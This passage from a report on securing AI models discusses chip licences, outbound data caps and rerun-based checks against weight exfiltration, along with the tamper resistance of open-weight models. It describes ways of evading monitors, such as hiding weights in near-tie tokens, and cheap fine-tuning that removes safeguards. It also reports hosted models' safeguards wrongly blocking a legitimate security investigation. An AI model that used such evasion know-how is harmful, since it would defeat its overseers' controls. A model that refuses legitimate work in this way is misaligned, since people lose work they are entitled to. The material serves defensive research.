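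People also disagree about whether the manufacturer, a government or an international body should be able to refuse a licence. Scher and Thiergart write mainly about agreements between rival states such as the United States and China, where the question is especially difficult. If both governments had to approve every renewal, either could shut down the other's data centres, but if one approval were enough, each could keep its own chips running while breaking the agreement.

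The risk of abuse is a serious objection even within one country. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was too broad for the company to apply selectively, and chip licences would make such an order much easier to enforce against people who had done nothing wrong. A government could also threaten to cut off a foreign country's hospitals and banks during a trade dispute. Buyers who feared this would have a strong reason to choose chips from elsewhere. NVIDIA publicly rejected kill switches in August 2025, arguing that hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. The company has a commercial interest in opposing kill switches, but its argument is still a good one.

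The other main objection is that a fault in the licensing service could stop chips all over the world at once, including those that run emergency services. Longer licences would give engineers more time to repair the service, but a 30-day licence could leave a dangerous model running for a month. The licensing body could give hospitals longer licences than other users, but thieves would then have a reason to seek access to hospitals' computing power.

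A lease on a single model carries much less risk of abuse. The customer agrees to it in a contract, and the developer can already withdraw the same model from its own servers. If the developer mistakenly refuses to renew the lease, the customer can still run something else on its chips. Developers could start with leases for their most dangerous models on partners' machines, using hardware they can already buy.

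## Limiting how fast weights can leave

Refusing to release a decryption key doesn't stop an intruder who reads the already decrypted weights from a machine's memory, but the intruder still has to get them out. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while a page of text fills a few kilobytes, so a developer can cap the data leaving the machines that hold the weights at a level high enough for answers to users but too low to move the weights quickly. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) credits Ryan Greenblatt with proposing such limits in 2024.

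### The arithmetic of a slow theft

The time a theft takes depends on two quantities:

**days needed = size of the file to be moved ÷ data the thief can send out per day**

If the developer has the same chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, the thief's chance of going unnoticed for *T* days is (1 − *p*)^*T*.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a thief wants a 2,000 GB file and can send out 20 GB a day, so the theft takes 100 days. If the developer has a 5 percent chance of noticing each day, the thief's chance of going unnoticed throughout is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. If he can shrink the file 16-fold before sending it, the theft takes 6.25 days and his chance of going unnoticed rises to about 73 percent.

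The result also depends heavily on *p*. Brown and colleagues assume that the developer has only a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the theft each day, because a careful thief would adjust his activity to keep that chance low. At that rate, even the 100-day theft would go unnoticed about 90 percent of the time. No developer seems to have published a measured value of *p*, so any calculation like this one is a rough guide.

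A very strict cap can help even if nobody detects the leak. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) points out that if stealing a model takes months or years, it may no longer be valuable by the time the leak is complete. At 0.1 GB a day, the 2,000 GB file would take about 55 years to leak.

### How small a stolen model can get

Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model has to work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller this lets the thief make the file, and claim compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs".

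The full tests covered two small open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The table shows their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 percent. The shrinkage is relative to a file that uses 16 bits per weight.

| Model | Bits per weight | Shrinkage | Original score | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
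| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 times | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 times | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 times | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 times | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 times | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 times | 70.5 | 48.5 |

The claim of 16-fold compression comes from the second row, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The repair used about 0.01 percent as much text as the original training, and random weights given the same repair scored no better than guessing, so the model's abilities must have survived in the compressed file.

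The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. But it got only a twentieth as much repair training, so more might have recovered some of the loss. The claims of more than 28-fold compression are extrapolations. For Llama-3-70B, Brown and colleagues suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible, because the compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals. They didn't test whether the compressed model could still answer questions, and they tested no frontier model.

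The saving also depends on the size of the file the thief starts with. Many companies already serve models at a half or a quarter of their original size. If a company stores its weights at 4 bits each, compressing them to 1.15 bits makes the file about 3.5 times smaller, not 14. Still, a developer that sets its cap by the full size of its weights probably has much less time than it thinks.

### Resisting compression and tracing stolen copies

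Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of protecting the weights by altering them. In one, they trained a model further to make its weights harder to compress. This increased the difficulty of compression by only 3 to 10 percent. If the thief's compressed file grew by a tenth, the 6.25-day theft in the example would take about seven days.

Another defence regularly rearranges the weights without affecting the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found that a thief could easily undo this for a single layer. Recovering the whole model at once was much harder, but they concluded that the defence isn't enough by itself.

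They were most enthusiastic about forensic watermarks, which are tiny changes to the weights that record when and where the developer created each copy. If a stolen copy turns up, the developer can read the mark to find out which data centre lost it, and has some evidence for a court. Adding the mark to one layer took about a tenth of a second, and the mark remained fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens.

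A watermark takes little enough effort to be worth adding, but it doesn't slow the theft or disable the copy. The developer also needs access to the stolen weights to read it. It would have that access if someone posted them online, as happened with LLaMA, but not if an intelligence agency kept them on its own computers. The researchers also tested the watermark fairly lightly. Repairing the smaller compressed model took a billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as the watermark test used, and they didn't test the mark against deliberate removal.

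### Checking answers against a trusted rerun

A cap has to let answers through, so a thief who controls the server can hide pieces of the weights inside them. A model usually has several reasonable choices for its next token. The thief can select among them to encode data for an accomplice posing as a customer, and the answers will still look normal.

Rinberg and colleagues propose catching this by rerunning a sample of the answers. A starting number called a seed determines the model's random choices, so a second machine with the same model, prompt and seed should choose the same tokens. The developer logs every prompt, answer and seed. A trusted machine then picks answers from the log at random, works out which tokens the model should have chosen and flags answers that don't fit.

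The match isn't perfect, because computers round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks. In the experiments, about 2 percent of tokens were uncertain for this reason, and a thief can hide data in them. He can send one bit where the checker would accept either of two tokens, and nothing where it would accept only one. Without a checker, he could send about 16 bits per token by choosing freely from a typical vocabulary.

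The researchers tested four open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chats. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the checker left a thief less than 0.5 percent of the original capacity, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long as if he could send anything at all. The checker would slow him down by less if he already had to write believable answers, because he could never have used the full capacity. A thief might also find prompts that produce more near-ties, and the paper leaves open how much that would help him.

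The paper's abstract gives a false alarm rate below 10⁻², or 1 percent, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, or 0.01 percent. Per million honest tokens, the first rate would mean up to 10,000 false alarms and the second would mean 100.

It also gives the example of a 1 TB model on a service with "1000Gb" of traffic per day, where theft would take about one day without the checker and more than 200 days with it. These figures are right only if "Gb" means gigabytes. It normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is 125 gigabytes. At that rate, the theft would take eight days without the checker and more than four years with it.

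The guarantee depends on several parts of the system that the intruder must not control:

- The checking machine runs honest code.
- The log is complete, and nobody can alter it.
- The thief can't predict which answers the machine will check.
- He can't choose the random numbers that the model uses.
- He has no other way to send data out, such as varying the delay between words.

An intruder skilled enough to take over the main servers might defeat some of these protections too. The checking machine holds a copy of the weights, so it is another target. But it is easier to protect than the main servers because it doesn't need to be fast and only has to send out its verdicts, so its outbound cap can be tiny.

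Checking also takes fairly little computing, because reading a finished answer takes less than writing one and the developer needs to check only a sample. If 1 percent of answers carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested how such a checker performs over long runs. They set the earlier method to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, a rule they chose themselves because Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine suspicious tokens. In series of 250 answers, the method raised an alarm on nearly every honest series and missed one type of attack completely. Frequent false alarms are unsurprising even at the lower false-positive rate of 0.01 percent. If each answer has 200 tokens, a series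 contains 50,000 tokens, and about five would be wrongly classed as dangerous.

Their own test adds up weak evidence over many answers. Its design keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1 percent or less, as long as later traffic resembles the honest traffic used to set it up. In their trials, it raised no false alarms and caught the thief every time he didn't know the random numbers, typically within 6 to 14 answers.

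A thief who did know them could hide data in the near-ties. On Qwen3-32B, the test always detected him when he sent 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never detected him within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. That rate is extremely slow for stealing weights, since a compressed file of 125 GB would take more than 30 trillion tokens to send.

But some secrets are much smaller than weights. At the same rate, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or roughly 30 answers. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a thief might copy an encrypted backup from a less protected system and then need only its key from the main servers. A limit designed for terabytes would not stop the key from leaving.

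### Making the limit tighter

An intruder with administrator privileges might be able to raise a cap set in software. That is a good reason to enforce the cap in hardware, as Thiergart and colleagues require for weight enclaves. They intend the hardware cap to prevent a theft even if every alarm fails.

The SL5 draft leaves companies to set the cap based on the size of the model and the attackers they expect, and it lists the exact thresholds as an open question. A company could reasonably start from how long it has taken to notice past breaches. OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare breach. To make a theft of the 125 GB file take that long, a developer would have to cap outgoing data at about 2.3 GB a day.

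Such a low cap may not allow enough output for legitimate work. To reduce output, the draft suggests removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or combining many results into one. A powerful model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside would carry out.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, suggest compressing the answers themselves. Ordinary text is very predictable, so a language model can help encode it in far fewer bits. With extra training for particular subjects, their system reduced real chat answers to about a tenth of their size without changing a word. On a set of competition mathematics problems, asking the model to rewrite its solutions concisely before compressing them reduced them to between 3 and 4 percent of their original size.

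If compression let the developer in the example cut its cap from 20 GB to 2 GB a day, the 125 GB file would take 62.5 days to steal instead of 6.25. With a 5 percent daily chance of detection, the thief's chance of going unnoticed would fall from 73 percent to about 4 percent. The developer would need a machine outside the boundary to decompress the text. That machine would have to reproduce the language model's calculations exactly, because a small numerical difference can garble the rest of the answer.

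The paper's most ambitious method sends only ten bits. A small model outside the boundary drafts a response and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it. The powerful model inside can work out the questions itself, so it sends only its ten answers, which the small model uses to revise its draft. Under this arrangement, the most dangerous models would have the strictest limits, and users would read text written by a weaker model.

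The researchers tested this with Claude Haiku as the small model and Claude Opus as the powerful one. Of the problems that Haiku initially got wrong but Opus could solve, ten answers let Haiku solve 23 to 72 percent on the easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones. The 72 percent comes from a set of only 12 problems.

Haiku achieved much of the improvement without Opus. When it answered its own questions, it recovered 19 percent of the problems on one set of school mathematics, compared with 23 percent with help from Opus. On competition mathematics it did slightly better alone. The researchers also gave Opus the correct solution, which it wouldn't have in real use, and they didn't test open-ended tasks such as creative writing or advice. Ordinary compression therefore looks much more useful for now than the ten-bit method.

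### Where a limit fails

An outbound limit applies only to data that leaves over a network. A 2,000 GB file fits on a pocket-sized drive, so searching bags does more to stop an employee with physical access than any network cap. The encrypted drives that the SL5 draft allows for large transfers, and their keys, therefore need as much protection as the enclave. A cap also doesn't stop distillation, because a competitor using that method collects the same kind of answers as any other customer.

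Small models are also hard to protect this way. A model with 30 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, fills 15 GB. At 20 GB a day, an attacker could copy all of it in 18 hours, even without compressing it further. This may be acceptable if the model is harmless, but a small model trained for one dangerous task could need as much protection as a large one.

A service that produces images, sound or video must send out far more data than one that produces text. Brown and colleagues estimated the effect for a model with 1.8 trillion weights, roughly what they assumed for GPT-4, on a service with 100 million daily users. The table shows the results of their formula for the highest values they considered, with a thief who controls 200,000 accounts and can hide stolen data in a tenth of the output. The last column assumes the thief can make the file 32 times smaller, which is more compression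 than they fully tested.

| Output per account each day | Full file of 3,600 GB | Compressed file |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

No security team could investigate and respond within seven minutes, so only an automatic cut-off would help in that case. The developer can avoid some of this problem by putting the language model on separate servers and producing voice or video elsewhere, so that only text has to leave the machines that hold the language model's weights. This wouldn't work for a single model that generates the video itself.

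Finally, a thief who breaks into several sites can take a different part of the file from each. With ten sites that each allow 20 GB a day, the 100-day theft in the first example takes ten days. If each site has an independent 5 percent chance of noticing him each day, his chance of going unnoticed stays at 0.6 percent, because he faces ten chances of detection every day, but the developer has much less time to respond. Rinberg and colleagues, in their paper on verification, imagine 10,000 servers each leaking a ten-thousandth of the weights, a theft that could be over before anyone intervened. A developer can prevent this by setting one total limit for all its sites and cutting off every site when their combined traffic reaches it. However, any partner that runs the model would have to share its traffic figures and obey the same cut-off.

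## Public weights and safeguards meant to survive tampering

Limits on outgoing data protect weights that a developer wants to keep private. They no longer help once the developer publishes the weights or a thief gets them out, because someone else then has a working copy. The harm that copy can do depends on the model's abilities and on whether people could get the same abilities elsewhere.

### Why publication can't be undone

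Once a user has downloaded a model, their program runs it without contacting the developer, so the developer has no connection to cut. Leases based on confidential computing don't help, because they work by withholding a decryption key and published weights are unencrypted.

People also compress copies of a model to fit smaller machines, train them further or merge them with other models, then upload the results under new names. A host can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search on Hugging Face for "abliterated" models, which are altered to stop refusing requests, finds more than 8,000.

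*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes that year's International AI Safety Report, which found "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". (Kyle O'Brien, the lead author, is not the O'Brien who co-wrote *Deployment corrections*.) A developer can still make a dangerous model harder to find, or help people protect themselves from it. The table shows what each measure can do, first for a model the developer published and then for a stolen one.

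| Measure | Published weights | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the official download | Stops new downloads from the developer, but not from anyone who re-uploaded the file | No effect, because there was no official download |
| Change the licence | May deter honest companies from using later versions | No effect on a thief, who never had a licence |
| Ask hosts to delete copies | Makes the model harder to find, but leaves private copies and uncooperative hosts | Helps only if the thief posts the file |
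| Publish a repaired version | Protects users who install it | No effect on the thief's copy |
| Warn users and likely victims | Lets people defend themselves while the model keeps working | The same, if the developer knows about the theft |
| Cut off rented computing power | Hard to do without hitting many legitimate users | Stops a thief whose cloud company identifies him |

Changing the licence is a weak way to withdraw an open model. Apache 2.0, a common licence for open models, grants rights that the developer can't revoke, so people who already have the model can keep using it under the old terms. A stricter licence on the next version could still affect businesses that follow licence terms, such as banks, but criminals would ignore it.

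Warnings are most useful when the people who get them can act on them. If a model has become good at attacking a certain program, the program's users can install a fix, but there may be no similar fix for a biological danger.

A developer can do little about a flaw in a model it has published. In September 2026, the security company Mindgard jailbroke Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and got it to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot but had heard nothing back when CBS News published its article. Even a quick fix would have helped only people who chose to install the repaired model. Anthropic, by contrast, could add a new classifier for every Fable user after Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak.

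### What a thief needs to run the model

A thief who doesn't publish the weights must own or rent the hardware to run them. If the stolen file is 2,000 GB and he uses H100 chips with 80 GB of memory each, he needs at least 25 chips to hold the weights, which in practice means four servers of eight chips. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, assume a price of $4 per hour for one H100. At that price, the four servers would cost $128 an hour, or about $3,100 a day. If he compressed the file to a quarter of its size, one server would be enough, at about $770 a day.

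These costs would discourage a hobbyist, but a criminal group that expected a large ransom could easily pay them, and they would be negligible for a state. They cover serving only a few users at a time. A thief who wanted to sell access to thousands of people would need far more chips and be easier to spot.

A private theft gives fewer people access to the model than publication does, but the thief can publish the weights at any time, as somebody did with LLaMA in 2023.

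### What tamper resistance means

Nobody can recall a copy of a model's weights, so a developer may try to make the model less dangerous before releasing it. *Tamper resistance* is how hard it is for someone who holds the weights to remove the model's safeguards or restore abilities the developer removed. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model still does well on a safety test after a broad range of strong attacks. They exclude attackers who would spend a large share of the original training cost, because those attackers could train their own model.

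Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of how much effort an attacker needs to remove a safeguard. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare it to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means that the safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, so buyers know not to rely on it against someone with better tools and much more time.

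Most researchers measure how hard a safeguard is to remove by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples. They count the steps, the amount of text or the money an attacker needs before the model performs as well as one that never had the safeguard. Steps are a poor unit for comparing papers because the amount of text in each step varies. One step covered up to about 33,000 tokens in the attacks on the Deep Ignorance models and about 262,000 in the fine-tuning by Maiwald and colleagues.

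Money is a better measure if it covers all the attacker's costs, which include renting chips, collecting suitable training examples, and having or hiring someone who knows how to use them.

Developers build safeguards into the weights in four main ways, most commonly by training the model to refuse harmful requests. This leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to undo that training. Companies sometimes weaken the refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model for harmless business purposes.

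Unlearning is a second round of training that makes the model do badly on a dangerous subject. In one version, the developer pushes the model's internal response to dangerous text towards random noise. A little fine-tuning can often recover much of the knowledge, even though unlearning looks more thorough than training the model to refuse.

A developer can also train a model to resist tampering by simulating attacks on it during training and adjusting the weights until those attacks stop working. The last approach is to leave dangerous material out of the data used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, so that the model never learns it.

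### How the first strong claims failed

Tamirisa and colleagues used a method they called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, to resist tampering. They measured the results with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its questions exclude directly hazardous information. Guessing earns about 25 percent.

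Without a defence, the model scored 70.5 percent on the biology questions. TAR reduced this to 28.1 percent, and the score averaged 35.2 percent after up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks. With RMU, an ordinary unlearning method, the score started at 31.2 percent but rose to 64.9 percent after the same attacks. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3 to 54.7 percent. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for the normal model.

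This was the first result to suggest that strong resistance might be possible, but further tests soon undermined it. Qi and colleagues tested a later version of TAR, which was claimed to resist 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. They repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random choices made during training. The published scores were within the range they found, but the best run of each attack brought the biology score above 60 percent, close to the undefended model's score. The average over attacks is misleading here because an attacker can keep the best result and discard the rest. Another defence, RepNoise, failed in the same way.

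Qi and colleagues also found that TAR had damaged the model in ways the original tests missed. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 74.4 percent to 4.8 percent, and it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Few people would use a model this damaged, and part of TAR's apparent safety came from making the model worse at nearly everything.

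One of their findings is less convincing. An earlier TAR model scored above 45 percent on the biology test when they changed the question format, which they took as a sign that it had kept the knowledge. But O'Brien and colleagues later found that always choosing the longest answer earns 46 percent on that test. The scores above 60 percent are much better evidence.

Wider tests have since confirmed the general finding. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, including TAR. It tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack, and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. On a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully harmful), every model's answers to harmful requests scored above 0.74 after at least one attack.

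Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that compared developers' claims with independent tests. Papers that propose a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred at most. A company that wants to rely on tamper resistance should therefore pay somebody else to try to break it. But these tests dealt mainly with refusals, and removing a refusal through prompting or training can't make a model share something it never learned.

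### Leaving dangerous material out

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model that never learned about a dangerous subject is harder to tamper with. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, 8 to 9 percent of the total. A milder version ran some of these documents through a classifier and restored the ones classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

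The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and did about as well as the others on everything else. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted this training substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly disabled those added safeguards, but the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge.

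This is the best result so far for a language model of that size, but running 10,000 steps costs little. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the attack takes about ten hours on one H200 chip and costs $50, and that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting this text is the main obstacle, since WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its questions and data. They suggest that collecting good material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help.

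Defeating the safeguard could cost $100 or several hundred times as much, depending on whether the attacker already has the data. The added expense of collecting the data is also fragile protection, because once one person collects and shares it, everyone else pays only for computing.

Developers usually publish the weights of protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained versions with between 8 million and 3 billion weights and removed viral proteins from the training data. Filtering made the larger models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged.

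Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost $47 to $79. The cost rises with model size, since the same recovery on a model with 650 million weights would cost about $15. The filter itself was also weaker than the averages suggest, because at the largest size the drop in the ability to predict mutations was statistically clear for only one family of viruses.

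### Newer methods

Several methods from 2026 try to improve on filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual words or word pieces instead of whole documents, so the model can still learn from the rest of the document.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) follow every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining with one step that makes the model worse at predicting text from some of the removed documents. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to about 1 billion weights. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text an attacker needed to make each model predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

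| Model size (weights) | Filtering only | Filtering, then RMU unlearning | Token-level filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over filtering grew from about three times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. If that trend continued to frontier models, it would matter a lot, but nobody has shown that it does. Even in the largest model, an attacker could undo the safeguard with about 0.01 percent as much text as the roughly 20 billion tokens the model learned from.

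The advantage was smaller on medical questions than on predicting medical text. By the end of the longest attacks, the DETER models answered those questions at least as well as models with token-level filtering. DETER also made the largest model somewhat worse at biology, the harmless subject closest to medicine, than filtering alone did.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) instead confines a dangerous ability to a separate part of the model, which the developer can then remove. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, this worked about as well as filtering, and far better when only some of the dangerous training data was labeled. A developer could publish the model without the dangerous part and host the complete version for approved users. It could still withdraw the hosted version.

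### When the missing knowledge is in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information if it appears in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats from the abstracts of research papers, with help from Claude. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. Anyone who connects such a model to a search engine might therefore get around part of the filter without changing the weights.

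A second safeguard, *circuit breaking*, stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts. Circuit breaking is a kind of unlearning that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the information is that easy to find, a person could look it up without the model. This is a fair point about simple facts, but they designed the questions to be easy for a non-expert with the abstract, so the test gives little evidence about whether a filtered model could explain a difficult paper or combine ten of them. That kind of help would be much more valuable to an attacker, and a more capable model would presumably be better at it.

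Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but it doesn't reliably prevent toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up almost anywhere in its training data. Hacking ability may also be hard to filter out, because much of it depends on general programming skill that customers want.

An attacker also does not have to fine-tune the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal calculations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning takes, so a safeguard that resists fine-tuning may still be easy to get around.

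### What this does for a leaked hosted model

If a developer has filtered a hosted model's training data, anyone who steals the weights gets a model with the same gaps in its knowledge. That would reduce the harm from a leak, which the developer could not undo by withdrawing the model. Even a weak safeguard might stop a thief who lacks the skill or data to remove it, though it would do little against a state.

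But developers often want their hosted models to have the dangerous knowledge, since it is useful to doctors, biologists and security staff. They let the model learn it and rely on classifiers to keep it from people who might misuse it. Qi and colleagues note that moderation, monitoring and access controls no longer apply once the weights are public. They don't apply to a stolen copy either. Someone who stole the weights behind Fable 5 would also have the model behind Mythos 5, because the two differ only in their safeguards. The only safeguards left would be any refusals Anthropic had trained into the weights, which are the easiest kind to remove.

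So a hosted model that is quite safe in its developer's hands can still be very dangerous if someone steals it. Testing the product with its classifiers switched on doesn't measure that danger. The developer also has to test the model without them and use the result to decide how well to guard the weights.

Developers can narrow the gap. A company that can confine a dangerous ability to one part of a model could run the model without that part on most of its servers and keep the complete version in a single well-guarded place. A thief who broke into an ordinary server would get the less dangerous version. O'Brien and colleagues suggest another option: the developer filters the model's training data and gives the model a database of the missing knowledge only when it is working for a trusted user. The developer could switch off the database without withdrawing the model, and someone who stole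 only the weights wouldn't have the database.

### If a similar model is already public

Withdrawing a hosted model takes away only the capabilities people can't get elsewhere. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues put open-weight models six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. In February 2026, Hossain and colleagues put the lag at "only several months", and in October Maiwald and colleagues put it at "a few months". The lag is probably less than a year, but these are passing remarks in papers about other subjects, so a more exact number would be a guess.

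The effect of withdrawing a model also varies by task. When Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, it admitted that K3 trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall. But the company claims K3 beats GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which had come out only weeks before, at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News. If Moonshot's own tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 in August would have done nothing to stop people from getting help with that task, but it might have made a real difference for other tasks.

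Suppose a hosted model comes out on 1 January and open models are six months behind. If the developer discovers a danger and withdraws the model on 1 March, people lose the dangerous ability for about four months. That could be long enough to repair vulnerable software. If the developer doesn't withdraw it until August, anyone willing to switch can already use an open model with the same ability.

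Late withdrawal can even make things worse. Anthropic found the biological misuse of Claude because it could see how people were using the model. If those users had moved to an open model, perhaps nobody would have noticed them. When a good substitute exists, a developer should usually block the dangerous use and keep monitoring rather than withdraw the model.

The lag could grow if Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open models, can't get enough chips. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports leaked comments by DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, who said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. However, an American official said Moonshot had trained K3 on NVIDIA chips smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. Tighter controls might delay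 the next substitute, but they wouldn't affect K3, which people have already downloaded.

### The case for publishing weights

The best argument for open weights is that defenders need them. Hugging Face tried to use advanced hosted models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. The safeguards that make those models safer for the public misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

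In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. They also argued that openness lets more people find and fix flaws, but acknowledged "real and distinct risks". Anthropic's Dario Amodei didn't sign, and days later he wrote that open weights seemed at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it.

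Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that free AI should be great for chips. The Hugging Face case supports the letter's point about defence, but it doesn't show that every defender needs the most dangerous models without restrictions. A hosted service for verified security teams might also have worked if Hugging Face had already had access to one.

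Research is another good reason to publish weights, because people outside a company need a model's weights to test how its safeguards respond when those weights are changed. Hossain and colleagues could compare 21 models because their developers had published them, and Qi and colleagues could check the claims for TAR because its creators had released the defended model.

Open weights also give people independence. Companies that relied on Fable lost it for about 18 days because of an order nobody had explained to them, while a company with its own copy of Kimi could keep working. Huang argues that a world with a single AI model would have a single point of failure. Independence benefits a hospital or a small country, and it comes from the same property that makes a dangerous open model impossible to withdraw.

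For most models these benefits probably outweigh the risks, especially if similar weights are already public. The balance is much harder to judge for a model that would be the first to give ordinary people serious help with a biological weapon. Dean Ball, a policy writer whose critics accuse him of speaking for OpenAI, thinks frontier models are approaching the point where publishing their weights is too dangerous without a major technical breakthrough in safety.

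A developer unsure whether to publish a model's weights could host the model first and publish the weights several months later. That would let it learn from real use while it could still withdraw the model, and researchers would eventually get the weights. Before publishing, it would also have to test the model as an attacker might use it, with the safeguards removed and any missing knowledge supplied. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that the leading open-weight developers were running comprehensive tests of this kind.
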